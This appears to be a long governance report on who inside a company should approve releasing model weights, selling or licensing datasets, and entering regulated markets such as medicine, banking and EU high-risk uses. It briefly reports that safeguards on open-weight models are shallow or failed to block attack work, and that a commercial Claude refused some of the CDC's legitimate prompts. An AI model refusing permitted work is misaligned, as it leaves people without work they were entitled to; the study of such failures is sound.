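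Amazon had good commercial reasons to release Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) says customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. Ergo is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, and its engineers optimised it for Amazon's own chips, as Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports. Amazon gives the model away but earns money if customers rent those chips to run it.

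An approver at Amazon could also argue that Ergo added little to what programmers could already download. In Amazon's runs of the coding test DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%. But coding scores don't show whether Ergo would add little in hacking or biology. Finding out would require tests of an altered version, like those OpenAI ran.

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, the first time it had done so for a model in its top Max series, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). In November, it did not release the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max, and it plans to publish only smaller Qwen4 models.

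Alibaba's reasons for withholding the weights are unclear. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so safety may have played a part. But Alibaba took those precautions with a model it was going to host anyway, and it had been looking for ways to charge large users of the previous model. Withholding the weights is the surest way to collect that money, because nobody else can then host the model.

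Meta is the clearest example of who decides whether to release weights, and its policy has changed more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford openness because it did not make its money by selling access to models. In its 2025 framework, Meta says it will not release a model it rates as high risk. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the model against the framework, which does not commit Meta to publishing one.

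In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that leaders of Meta's new AI lab had discussed moving to closed models, which would need Zuckerberg's approval. Later that month, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, but by December Amazon was comparing Ergo with a downloadable model called Muse Spark Open.

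Meta may have had sound reasons for each change. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who blocked a release, so making weight releases a reserved matter would restrain him less than it would a hired chief executive. But he would still have to explain his reasons to the board and leave a record of the decision.

### Whether partial or staged access would do

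Developers can provide many of the benefits of open weights without publishing the weights. A customer who wants a specialised model may be content to train it on the developer's servers. A researcher who needs to examine the weights could do so in a secure facility. The team that proposes a release should have to explain which users these arrangements would not serve and why.

The scheme in *Beyond the Binary* sorts models by danger. Evaluators first test a model against specific threats, such as an attack on a power grid. They then compare the results with safety thresholds, which Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to help develop. The result determines how much access people get:

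1. Anyone may download a model that stays below the thresholds, which they expect to include most models.
2. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials the developer has checked may download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already screen their users in this way.
3. Where even that would be too risky, researchers may work with the model in a closed environment without access to the raw weights.
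4. If no arrangement is safe enough, the developer does not release the model.

A developer can move a model to a more open tier when it has credible evidence that it can control the risks. Özcan and colleagues suggest a safety case as one way to present this evidence, and expect that better tools for tracing copies might eventually make wider release safer. They do not propose numerical thresholds.

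The second tier is the riskiest part of this scheme because a single leak makes the weights public, as in the first tier. Meta gave researchers the weights of its original LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. A matrix should therefore require the same approval for sending weights to selected outsiders as for publishing them. The closed environment in the third tier is much safer because the developer can still shut it down.

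Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to a single model over time, so that defenders can prepare before attackers get it. The table sets out its stages in a rough order:

| Stage | Who gets access | What the stage is for |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access | Selected defenders | Finding and repairing weaknesses before the public can exploit them |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
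| Access to the model's internal workings | Vetted safety researchers | Studying how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
| Monitored public access | Everyone | Learning how people misuse the model |
| Open weights | Everyone | Letting people run and change the model without the developer |

The stages are not a fixed sequence, and a model may never reach the last one. At each point, the developer is supposed to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The evidence covers both the model and the world around it, so a model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once software makers fix the flaws it can exploit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is an example of the first stage.

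Thinking Machines admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process. Without those criteria, an executive who wants to publish can always say the world is ready. The company also sells Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service, so it would profit if customers settled for the hosted fine-tuning stage.

A developer could write its own conditions in the meantime. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, it might require that:

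- the makers of the 50 most exposed programs have fixed the flaws the model found;
- an altered version stays below the company's absolute limit for hacking;
- 90 days of monitored public use have produced no serious attack.

If the model failed any of these conditions, access would not change. The third condition is the weakest, because a competent attacker who expects the weights in 90 days has good reason to wait.

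Staging also makes honest users wait. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and published the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. At the current pace of AI development, a model could be out of date before such a schedule ended. Thinking Machines therefore says the stages have to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant.

### The dispute over open weights

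The case for releasing weights is strongest in research. Arditi and colleagues were able to show how shallow refusals are because they could study the weights, and developers of closed models can learn from the result. Cybersecurity defenders also benefit. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest on AI and cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

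Open weights also help people who cannot or will not send their data to an AI company. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own servers, so patient records stay within the hospital, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price.

Competition is another benefit. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train Inkling, and Cursor built a product on the same model. If only a few companies hold strong models, everyone else depends on their prices, their rules and their judgement about what a model should refuse. The economic value of these benefits is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer it from older research on open-source software.

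The case for restricting the release of weights is that the harm may fall on people other than those who benefit. One hospital gains from running a model privately, but another may lose its records to an attacker using the same model. Defenders can use the model too, but they must repair thousands of systems, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. In UK and US government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

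Both sides can accept most of these facts, but they disagree mainly about whether a delay does any good. If open models will match today's closed ones within four to seven months, one developer may achieve little by withholding its weights. But a few months is long enough to fix many known flaws, and the gap between open and closed models exists partly because the most capable developers keep their weights private.

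According to Forkast, the White House official Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot covertly trained on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If this is true, rivals can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights. This would somewhat weaken the case for withholding weights, although a hosting company can at least look for such copying and close the accounts involved.

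US policy appears to favour open-weight models. The government's voluntary review of powerful models before release reportedly exempts American models with open weights. An exemption spares small developers a delay and may help American models compete with Chinese ones. But it also means that the government would skip the models that nobody can recall after release, even though it would review those their developers can switch off. A company's board can close this gap for its own models by requiring an independent test before any major weight release, whether or not the government asks for one.

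### What the matrix should say

A developer that wants to publish some of its models could use a row like this:

| Decision | Research or product team | Reviewers | Chief executive | Board committee | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish model weights, or give a copy to anyone outside the company | Proposes the release and explains why hosted access would not do | Heads of safety and security and the general counsel may each veto | Approves models that meet every condition on a low-risk list; may stop any release before upload | Chooses an outside tester; alone may lift a veto | Approves all other releases |

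The low-risk list keeps the board from having to vote on every small tool. Its conditions should be facts that staff can check. A model might qualify if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, if its training data contained nothing personal or confidential, and if an altered version scored below named downloadable models on tests of hacking and biology. A model that failed any condition would go to the full board.

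The row should also set a minimum period between hosted access and publication of the weights. Moonshot allowed 12 days. Assuming AISI had worked at the same speed, 60 days would have been enough for its results to arrive before the weights were published. The board would approve hosted access and publication separately, so that a successful launch did not automatically lead to a release.

Many companies would be wise to make the release of model weights a reserved matter even though it costs little, because the escalation formula sets its lowest threshold when a company can recover none of the loss. Few developers publish more than a handful of major models a year, and a release can still go ahead after waiting a month for a board meeting, so the usual objection that boards are slow and overworked is weak here.

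An ordinary company with no plans to publish a model still has reason to include a row for releasing weights. An engineer who has adapted a model on the company's data might upload it to a public site just to share it with a colleague. The company can prevent this by keeping the weights on a system that requires two people, one of them from security, to approve any transfer out.

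## Approving the sale or licensing of datasets

A company that sells a dataset loses control of it, much as a developer does when it publishes model weights. Even if the buyer later deletes every copy, models trained on the data will still reflect it. A regulator can order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, but a seller can normally rely only on its contract.

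### What companies sell, and on what terms

Developers train general models mostly on text and images, so a publisher may license its archive and a social network may license its users' posts. Companies also sell records about individual customers, such as their purchases. Hospitals hold scans and test results, and carmakers and other manufacturers hold sensor readings.

Some companies sell examples that people have labelled by writing good answers or marking what a picture shows. Labels can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its models. In 2025, Google reportedly planned to stop using the labelling company Scale AI after Meta, a rival, bought 49% of it.

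| Form of deal | What the buyer receives | What the seller can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | A copy, usually for any lawful use | Almost nothing |
| Licence for an archive | A copy, for stated uses and a stated period | Sue over misuse; demand deletion when the licence ends |
| Licence for a live feed | New material as it appears | The same, and cut off the supply |
| Supervised access | Permission to work with the data on the seller's system | Monitor the work, check what leaves and close the account |

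Supervised access gives the seller the most control. The seller can also screen applicants. Most institutions protect sensitive genetic data with such screening, known as controlled access, according to *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*. Applicants generally have to show a legitimate research purpose and suitable qualifications. In federated analysis, the data stay with each owner. The researcher sends each owner a program to run on the data and gets back only the results.

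A developer that wants to train a large model on its own chips will usually insist on a copy of the dataset, but a drug company that wants to test one idea on hospital records may need only supervised access. The team proposing a sale should explain why supervised access would not be enough.

### Six questions before signature

Companies rarely publish who reviews their data deals. This table gives a workable division of review duties, based on who normally has the relevant knowledge. The data owner is the manager responsible for the dataset.

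| Question | Usual reviewer | What sends the deal to executives or the board |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company own the rights? | Data owner and counsel | Material whose origin nobody can trace |
| Did people consent to this use? | Privacy officer | A use that the original notice did not clearly mention |
| Could anyone identify individuals? | Privacy officer and security | Health, location or biometric data, or a failed test |
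| Who is the buyer? | Counsel and security | A data broker, certain foreign owners or an owner the buyer will not name |
| May the buyer resell the data or train on it? | Counsel | Any right to resell, or a permanent right to train |
| Does the deal arm a competitor? | Head of strategy | A buyer that wants the same customers, or an exclusive licence |

The order saves work, because a company that does not own the rights has no need to test for re-identification.

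### Rights and consent

A company can hold data lawfully without the right to sell it. Reddit's users keep ownership of their posts but grant Reddit a broad licence to use them and share them with other companies. A retailer that bought income estimates from a data broker, by contrast, may have promised not to pass them on. The data owner should list the source of each part of the dataset and remove anything counsel cannot clear.

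Consent was the main issue in the FTC's case against General Motors, announced in January 2025. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading enrolment process to sign drivers up for its OnStar service and Smart Driver feature. GM allegedly did not make clear that it collected data on their precise location and driving behaviour, which it sold to third parties. The FTC said the data came from millions of vehicles and that insurers could use it to set premiums.

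GM settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, reported in MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026), bans GM for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for lenders and insurers. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their connected vehicles, with exceptions such as giving a location to emergency services.

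In 2024, *The New York Times* reported, citing a GM employee, that Smart Driver's annual revenue was in the low millions of dollars. GM's total revenue in 2023 was about $172 billion. No plausible revenue threshold would have sent these sales to GM's board, but a rule requiring board approval to sell customers' location data would have.

The privacy officer should check consent by going through the sign-up process as a customer would. A sentence deep in the privacy policy is poor evidence that people agreed to a sale. If the company has changed the sign-up screens, the officer has to check each version and exclude data from customers who never saw a clear request.

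### Whether anyone could identify the people in the data

Removing names does not make a dataset anonymous. Suppose a hospital group wants to sell 200,000 records without names, each showing the patient's birth year, sex and postcode area. With 80 birth years, two sexes and 500 areas, there are 80,000 possible combinations, or an average of 2.5 patients each. If patients were spread across these combinations at random, about 8% of them would have a combination that no other patient in the dataset shared (e^−2.5 ≈ 0.08). With full birth dates, there would be 29.2 million combinations, and more than 99% of patients would be unique.

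To identify the person behind a unique record, an outsider still has to know those details and that the person was a patient there. An employer or former spouse may know both.

A company can, for example, require that every record share its details with at least 19 others, and make the data less precise until it does. This works badly for location data. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that, in the phone records of 1.5 million people, four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Before a sale of location data, a security team or an outside tester should try to identify a sample of people using information a buyer could easily get.

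*Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* warns that outsiders can easily re-identify people, but also that excessive restrictions keep researchers from data they could ethically and legally use. Reviewers should therefore be able to veto the deal or ask instead for less precise data or supervised access.

### Who the buyer is, and the US limits on bulk data

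A Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, sets numerical limits on data sales to some foreign buyers. It took effect in April 2025. The department's *Data Security Program* (2025), a compliance guide, explains that the rule addresses foreign adversaries' use of commercial activities to obtain Americans' sensitive data. The limits below come from eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), as updated to 13 August 2026.

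| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as large-scale protein analyses | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |
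| Precise location at listed government sites, or sensitive data marketed as being about government staff | Any amount |

The company must add up everything it has given the same buyer over the previous 12 months. If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest limit applies. The limits still apply if the data is encrypted or names are removed.

The rule lists six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers people who live in them, companies based there and foreign companies elsewhere that are at least half-owned by any of these. What an American company may do depends on the deal:

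| Deal involving data above the limits | Is it allowed? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or licence to a buyer the rule covers | No, without an exemption or a government licence | Report a rejected offer within 14 days |
| Sale or licence to any other foreign buyer | Yes, if the contract forbids resale to covered buyers | Report a known or suspected breach within 14 days; keep records for 10 years |
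| Supplier, employee or investor the rule covers gets access | Yes, under set security requirements, but never for "omic" data | Compliance programme, independent audit for each year with such a deal, records for 10 years |

The civil penalty can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

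The rule covers some deals that do not look like data sales. An app company breaks it if, within a year, it gives an advertising exchange in China the IP addresses and advertising IDs of more than 100,000 American users' devices. In another of the rule's examples, a Chinese-owned company in the US trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. If the company knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the records, selling access to the parent counts as selling the data. A developer that trains on sensitive data therefore needs to check who buys access to its models.

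The rule is about national security, so it does little to protect privacy within the US. An American carmaker could still sell location data from millions of cars to an American broker without crossing any of these limits. A sale below the limits can still be illegal, because a separate 2024 law bars data brokers from giving sensitive data about identifiable Americans to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, however few people the data covers.

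### Copying the limits into a matrix

Suppose an American company makes wristbands that track sleep and wants to license health records without names. It could put the federal limit into its matrix like this, counting each buyer's total over 12 months:

| Buyer | Number of people | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign, not covered by the rule | Up to 5,000 | Privacy officer and counsel, jointly |
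| Foreign, not covered by the rule | 5,001 to 10,000 | General counsel |
| Foreign, not covered by the rule | More than 10,000 | Board committee, with the required resale clause |
| Covered by the rule | Up to 10,000 | Full board, after counsel has checked other laws |
| Covered by the rule | More than 10,000 | Nobody, unless counsel confirms an exemption or a government licence |

The company sets its first threshold at half the legal limit because its counts may be wrong and the same buyer may return for more data. The last row of the matrix has to list "nobody" as the approver, because the chief executive might assume that a blank cell left the decision to them.

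Someone also has to keep a running total of the people whose records are licensed. If the company licensed the records of a different 4,000 people each time to a French laboratory in January, May and September, each deal alone would look small enough for the privacy officer and counsel to approve. But the May deal brings the total to 8,000, which requires the general counsel's approval, and the September deal brings it to 12,000, which requires the board committee's approval and the resale clause.

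The table covers only health data sold abroad. The company would need lower thresholds for location data, and a separate row for American buyers with criteria based on consent and the risk of re-identification. It should also name a lawyer to check regularly whether the government has changed the limits.

### When the buyer is also a competitor

Reddit publishes more about its data licences than most companies. Before going public in 2024, it disclosed contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, 404 Media reported. Reuters put its deal with Google at $60 million a year. Reddit also licenses its posts to OpenAI.

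Reddit (2026) includes licensing income in "other revenue", which rose from $15.2 million in 2023 to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025. Other revenue made up about 6% of total revenue in 2025, and advertising made up the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, other revenue was $48 million, up 35% from a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*).

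Reddit competes with the companies that buy its data. Its *Form 10-K* for 2024 lists Google, ChatGPT and Gemini among its competitors for people looking for information. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot that draws on Reddit may never visit the site or see its advertisements. Reddit's executives now want new deals to credit Reddit and send users to it, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

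The risk to advertising is large compared with the licence fees. Losing 7% of its 2025 advertising revenue would have cost Reddit more than it earned from all other sources, including licences. In October 2026, Reddit warned that if visits from search engines kept falling, its 130 million daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. The licences may not be causing the fall in visits, and Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, has said that many changes in search "are not visible to us". Losing those users might also reduce revenue less than the percentage suggests, because people who log in or use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, as Rijo notes.

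Refusing a licence might not keep Reddit's posts from competitors, since anyone can read them online. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had taken posts without permission. A licence at least brings in money and lets Reddit set terms. But a competitor probably cannot get a hospital's private scans unless the hospital agrees.

Short licences let a company reconsider a deal when it expires. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected another $143.7 million from contracts with original terms of more than a year, mostly content licences. Of this, $118.9 million was due in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. Unless Reddit had already renewed the contracts, most of this income would run out by the end of 2026, giving the company a chance to ask for better terms.

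Investors can make it harder to hold out for those terms. Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026, the day after it reported results without announcing a new deal. The Straits Times attributes the fall to disappointment over licensing, although analysts were also worried about user growth. A board in this position should agree its minimum terms on resale, training and credit before negotiations start and before anyone has offered money to drop them.

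### Data access committees in health research

Health researchers have long used data access committees to decide who may use sensitive records. *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) explains that these committees are usually independent bodies rather than individual researchers. A company could copy this by excluding anyone who earns a commission on a data deal from the group that approves it.

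The DIRECT research consortium has three levels of approval for data access, much like a governance matrix. According to *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium*, a small executive group, which includes database staff, project managers and people with legal and ethical expertise, reviews every request and immediately approves simple ones that clearly fit the project's purpose. More complicated requests go to the full committee, made up of the leaders of the project's main parts, and then to the management board.

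*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 35 committee members around the world. About 36% said their committee normally finished a review in less than a week, but 27% said it took at least four weeks. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete application, which 71% mentioned, and 34% mentioned checking the researcher's identity.

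The answers also suggest that committees would treat the same request differently. Some required a unanimous vote, just as many required a majority, and in others the chair decided. About 29% of respondents said that delays occurred because members interpreted the data-sharing terms differently. Although consent is one of the main things these committees protect, 37% rarely or never looked at the original consent form.

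The survey is small and dates from 2022. The researchers recruited some respondents through a working group on committee standards, and these respondents may be more careful than average. Only one respondent worked for a for-profit institution. The survey is better evidence of which problems a company should expect than of how common they are.

The Dementias Platform UK gives researchers access to data from many long-running health studies. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a target of 28 days for committee decisions, which took a median of 28 days and a mean of 40. About half therefore met the target, but some took far longer. The platform considers a project closed if a committee has not replied within 200 days.

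A company could avoid some of these delays by starting the review period only when the application is complete. It should also give reviewers time for the work, since 71% of the reviewers Lawson and colleagues surveyed said serving on the committee was not part of their job description. To check consistency, the company could occasionally send the same request to two groups of reviewers without telling either about the other. If one group approved "medical research" by an insurer and the other refused it, the company would know it had to define the term before the next deal.

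## Approving entry into a regulated market

A company that starts selling AI for medicine, banking or defence takes on a legal role, such as manufacturer, lender or contractor, with duties that can continue after the product is withdrawn. A company can usually just shut down an ordinary app that fails, but a medical device maker that leaves the EU market must still investigate serious incidents with devices in use and keep its technical documents for at least ten years after it sells the last device.

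Individuals may also be liable for what the company does. In 1975, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rats in one of its food warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, not that he intended any wrongdoing. Park was fined $250, but the law allows up to a year in prison, and it also covers medical devices.

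These are good reasons to reserve the decision to first enter a regulated field for the board, even if the pilot is cheap. Once the board has accepted the role, executives can approve most later products in the same field.

### A general model or a product for the field

In the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges from the seller's labels, advertisements and staff statements. A developer does not become a device maker just because a hospital buys its model to draft letters, but if a salesperson tells hospitals that the same model can spot sepsis, the company may have entered the device market without any executive deciding to.

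Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if someone else built the model. The same applies to a company that puts its own brand on an existing high-risk system. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

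A company can move gradually from a general product to a specialised one. People ask Microsoft's consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). In May 2026 the company launched Copilot Health, where users can combine their questions with medical records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft treated the launch as a new decision and reviewed the risks separately.

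A general product may also suit a specialised customer badly. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude instead of the government version, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners then adapted the service to the CDC's work.

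The matrix should give someone, usually the head of regulatory affairs, a veto over marketing claims about regulated uses such as health and credit. Sales of the general model can then follow the ordinary approval route, as long as neither the contract nor the advertising promises a regulated use.

### Medicine

The FDA lets companies sell most low-risk devices without a review. A company whose device is similar to one already on sale usually applies for clearance by showing that the two are substantially equivalent. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a process called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. The approver should know which route applies before setting a budget, because a trial can cost far more than the software.

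In the EU, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer must also have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs either a relevant degree and one year of professional experience, or four years of professional experience, and must make sure that staff check devices before release, keep the technical documents up to date and report serious incidents. A small company may use an outside expert for this role if the expert is permanently available.

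EU law forbids the manufacturer from penalising this person for doing the job properly, which is more protection than most safety reviewers have. The law does not explicitly give this person the right to block a launch, so the company should write that veto into the matrix. The company should also avoid giving the job to the head of product, who would then have to decide whether to veto their own launch.

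AI software changes more often than most devices, so filing a new application for every update would be slow. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise planned updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

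Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still catches at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test and raises no more false alarms than before. The head of quality could approve any update that passed. A proposal to use the software on children would fall outside the plan, so it would go back to the compliance officer, the chief medical officer and probably the FDA.

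### Banking

On 17 April 2026, the three main US federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk that many templates for banks still cite. They also withdrew related guidance on credit scoring and money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) has the full list.

The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

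The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. It covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that negotiates repayments. The regulators leave banks to work out suitable controls for such tools, so for now a bank's board has to write its own rule for them. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to ask for information on these systems.

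Under the guidance, banks should in most cases validate covered models before first use. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier, with closer monitoring or limits on use. Reviewers need expertise, independence and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", so a validator whom the head of lending can ignore would not qualify.

The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the seller keeps the code and training data secret. An AI developer that wants banks as customers should therefore gather evidence about the model's design, data and performance before it signs the first contract.

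*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how one bank approves a model that raises customers' credit limits. The team documents the model's data, its approval threshold and the tests for discrimination. The model goes live only after an independent model-risk unit reviews the document and internal audit then checks that everyone followed the steps.

In another example from the same source, risk staff ran a new lending model on 100 existing client files and asked relationship managers to compare its recommendations with their own. The bank approved the model once the recommendations matched often enough and the team understood why they sometimes differed. The test is cheap, and any lender could copy it. However, a model that agrees with managers may reproduce their prejudices, so this comparison does not replace the test for discrimination.

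The UK puts more emphasis on named individuals. A regulator must approve people before they take the most senior jobs at a bank, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can penalise them for a rule breach in their area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital are also expected to make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

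In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. The bank's move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulator found that he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. An executive who relies on a supplier's assurances when buying an AI system could face the same criticism.

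The matrix should give the right to approve market entry to the person the regulator will hold responsible. If a product head can launch a credit model but the chief risk officer answers to the regulator for it, the risk officer needs at least a veto.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk, with some exceptions, if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in exams. It also treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as most diagnostic software.

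In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

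A listed system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt from the duties until someone substantially modifies it, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For example, a company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 with none of the new duties, then become subject to all of them by replacing the tool's model in March 2028. The matrix should therefore assign substantial modifications to the same approver as new market entries.

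According to a commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and arrange for human oversight. They must also ensure the system is accurate and secure, and register it in an EU database.

Providers also need a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing, changes and incidents. It must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The law therefore requires a company selling high-risk AI in Europe to have at least part of a governance matrix.

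For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before sale without an outside body, so the company's own approval matters more. Someone then signs a declaration, with their name and position, that the system meets the requirements. The signer should not be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date, especially as the fine for breaking a provider's duties can reach €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

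The table gives one way to divide approval in the three fields:

| Entry | Confirms that the legal conditions are met | May also veto | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software | Person responsible for regulatory compliance | Chief medical officer, head of security | Board for the first device; chief executive for later ones |
| AI lending at a bank | Senior manager responsible for model risk | Independent validator, head of compliance | Board risk committee for the first product; chief risk officer for later ones |
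| Recruitment tool for the EU | Executive who signs the declaration | General counsel, head of testing | Board for the first high-risk system; chief executive for later ones |

### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

The law does not cover every use that could seriously harm people, so a company may want triggers of its own. Microsoft has run a review programme for sensitive uses since 2019. A product needs a review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

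- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as their access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict people's human rights.

Microsoft covers misuse as well as use, so a product team cannot avoid review by describing only what it hopes customers will do. In its wider process for generative AI, staff also answer a few factual questions, and a tool then assigns the relevant requirements.

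The programme has handled more than 1,900 cases, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar tools, and nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. About a fifth of these customer systems (roughly 28 cases) were for healthcare and life sciences, and about a tenth (roughly 13) were for financial services.

Microsoft breaks these figures down by subject, not outcome, so they do not show how often a review changed or stopped a product. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's 2023 claim that it had declined to build and deploy some applications. A count of refusals and imposed conditions would be better evidence that reviewers have real authority.

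Two case studies give some idea of what reviews lead to, although Microsoft chose both. For Copilot Health, reviewers and the product team worried that the system might use poor sources or answer without asking for important details. A user with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. Microsoft then released it, first to selected American adults.

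Copilot Cowork went through a review because it is an agent that can act on a user's behalf, including by sending emails and managing calendars. It asks for permission before sending or changing anything the user has not already authorised. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees, which the EU lists as a high-risk use. A company can sometimes avoid entering a regulated field by building this kind of limit into a general product. Cowork had a limited release in March 2026 and became generally available in June.

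### Entering in stages

On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and the physician's role shrinks as the number of patients grows:

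| Patients | What the physician does | Right in a governance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | Approval |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Reversal |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Reversal, for the cases in the sample |

After the first 100 patients, a mistake can reach a patient before the physician sees it. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which the patient can stop using, but it would be much harder to justify for a drug that can cause permanent damage with one dose.

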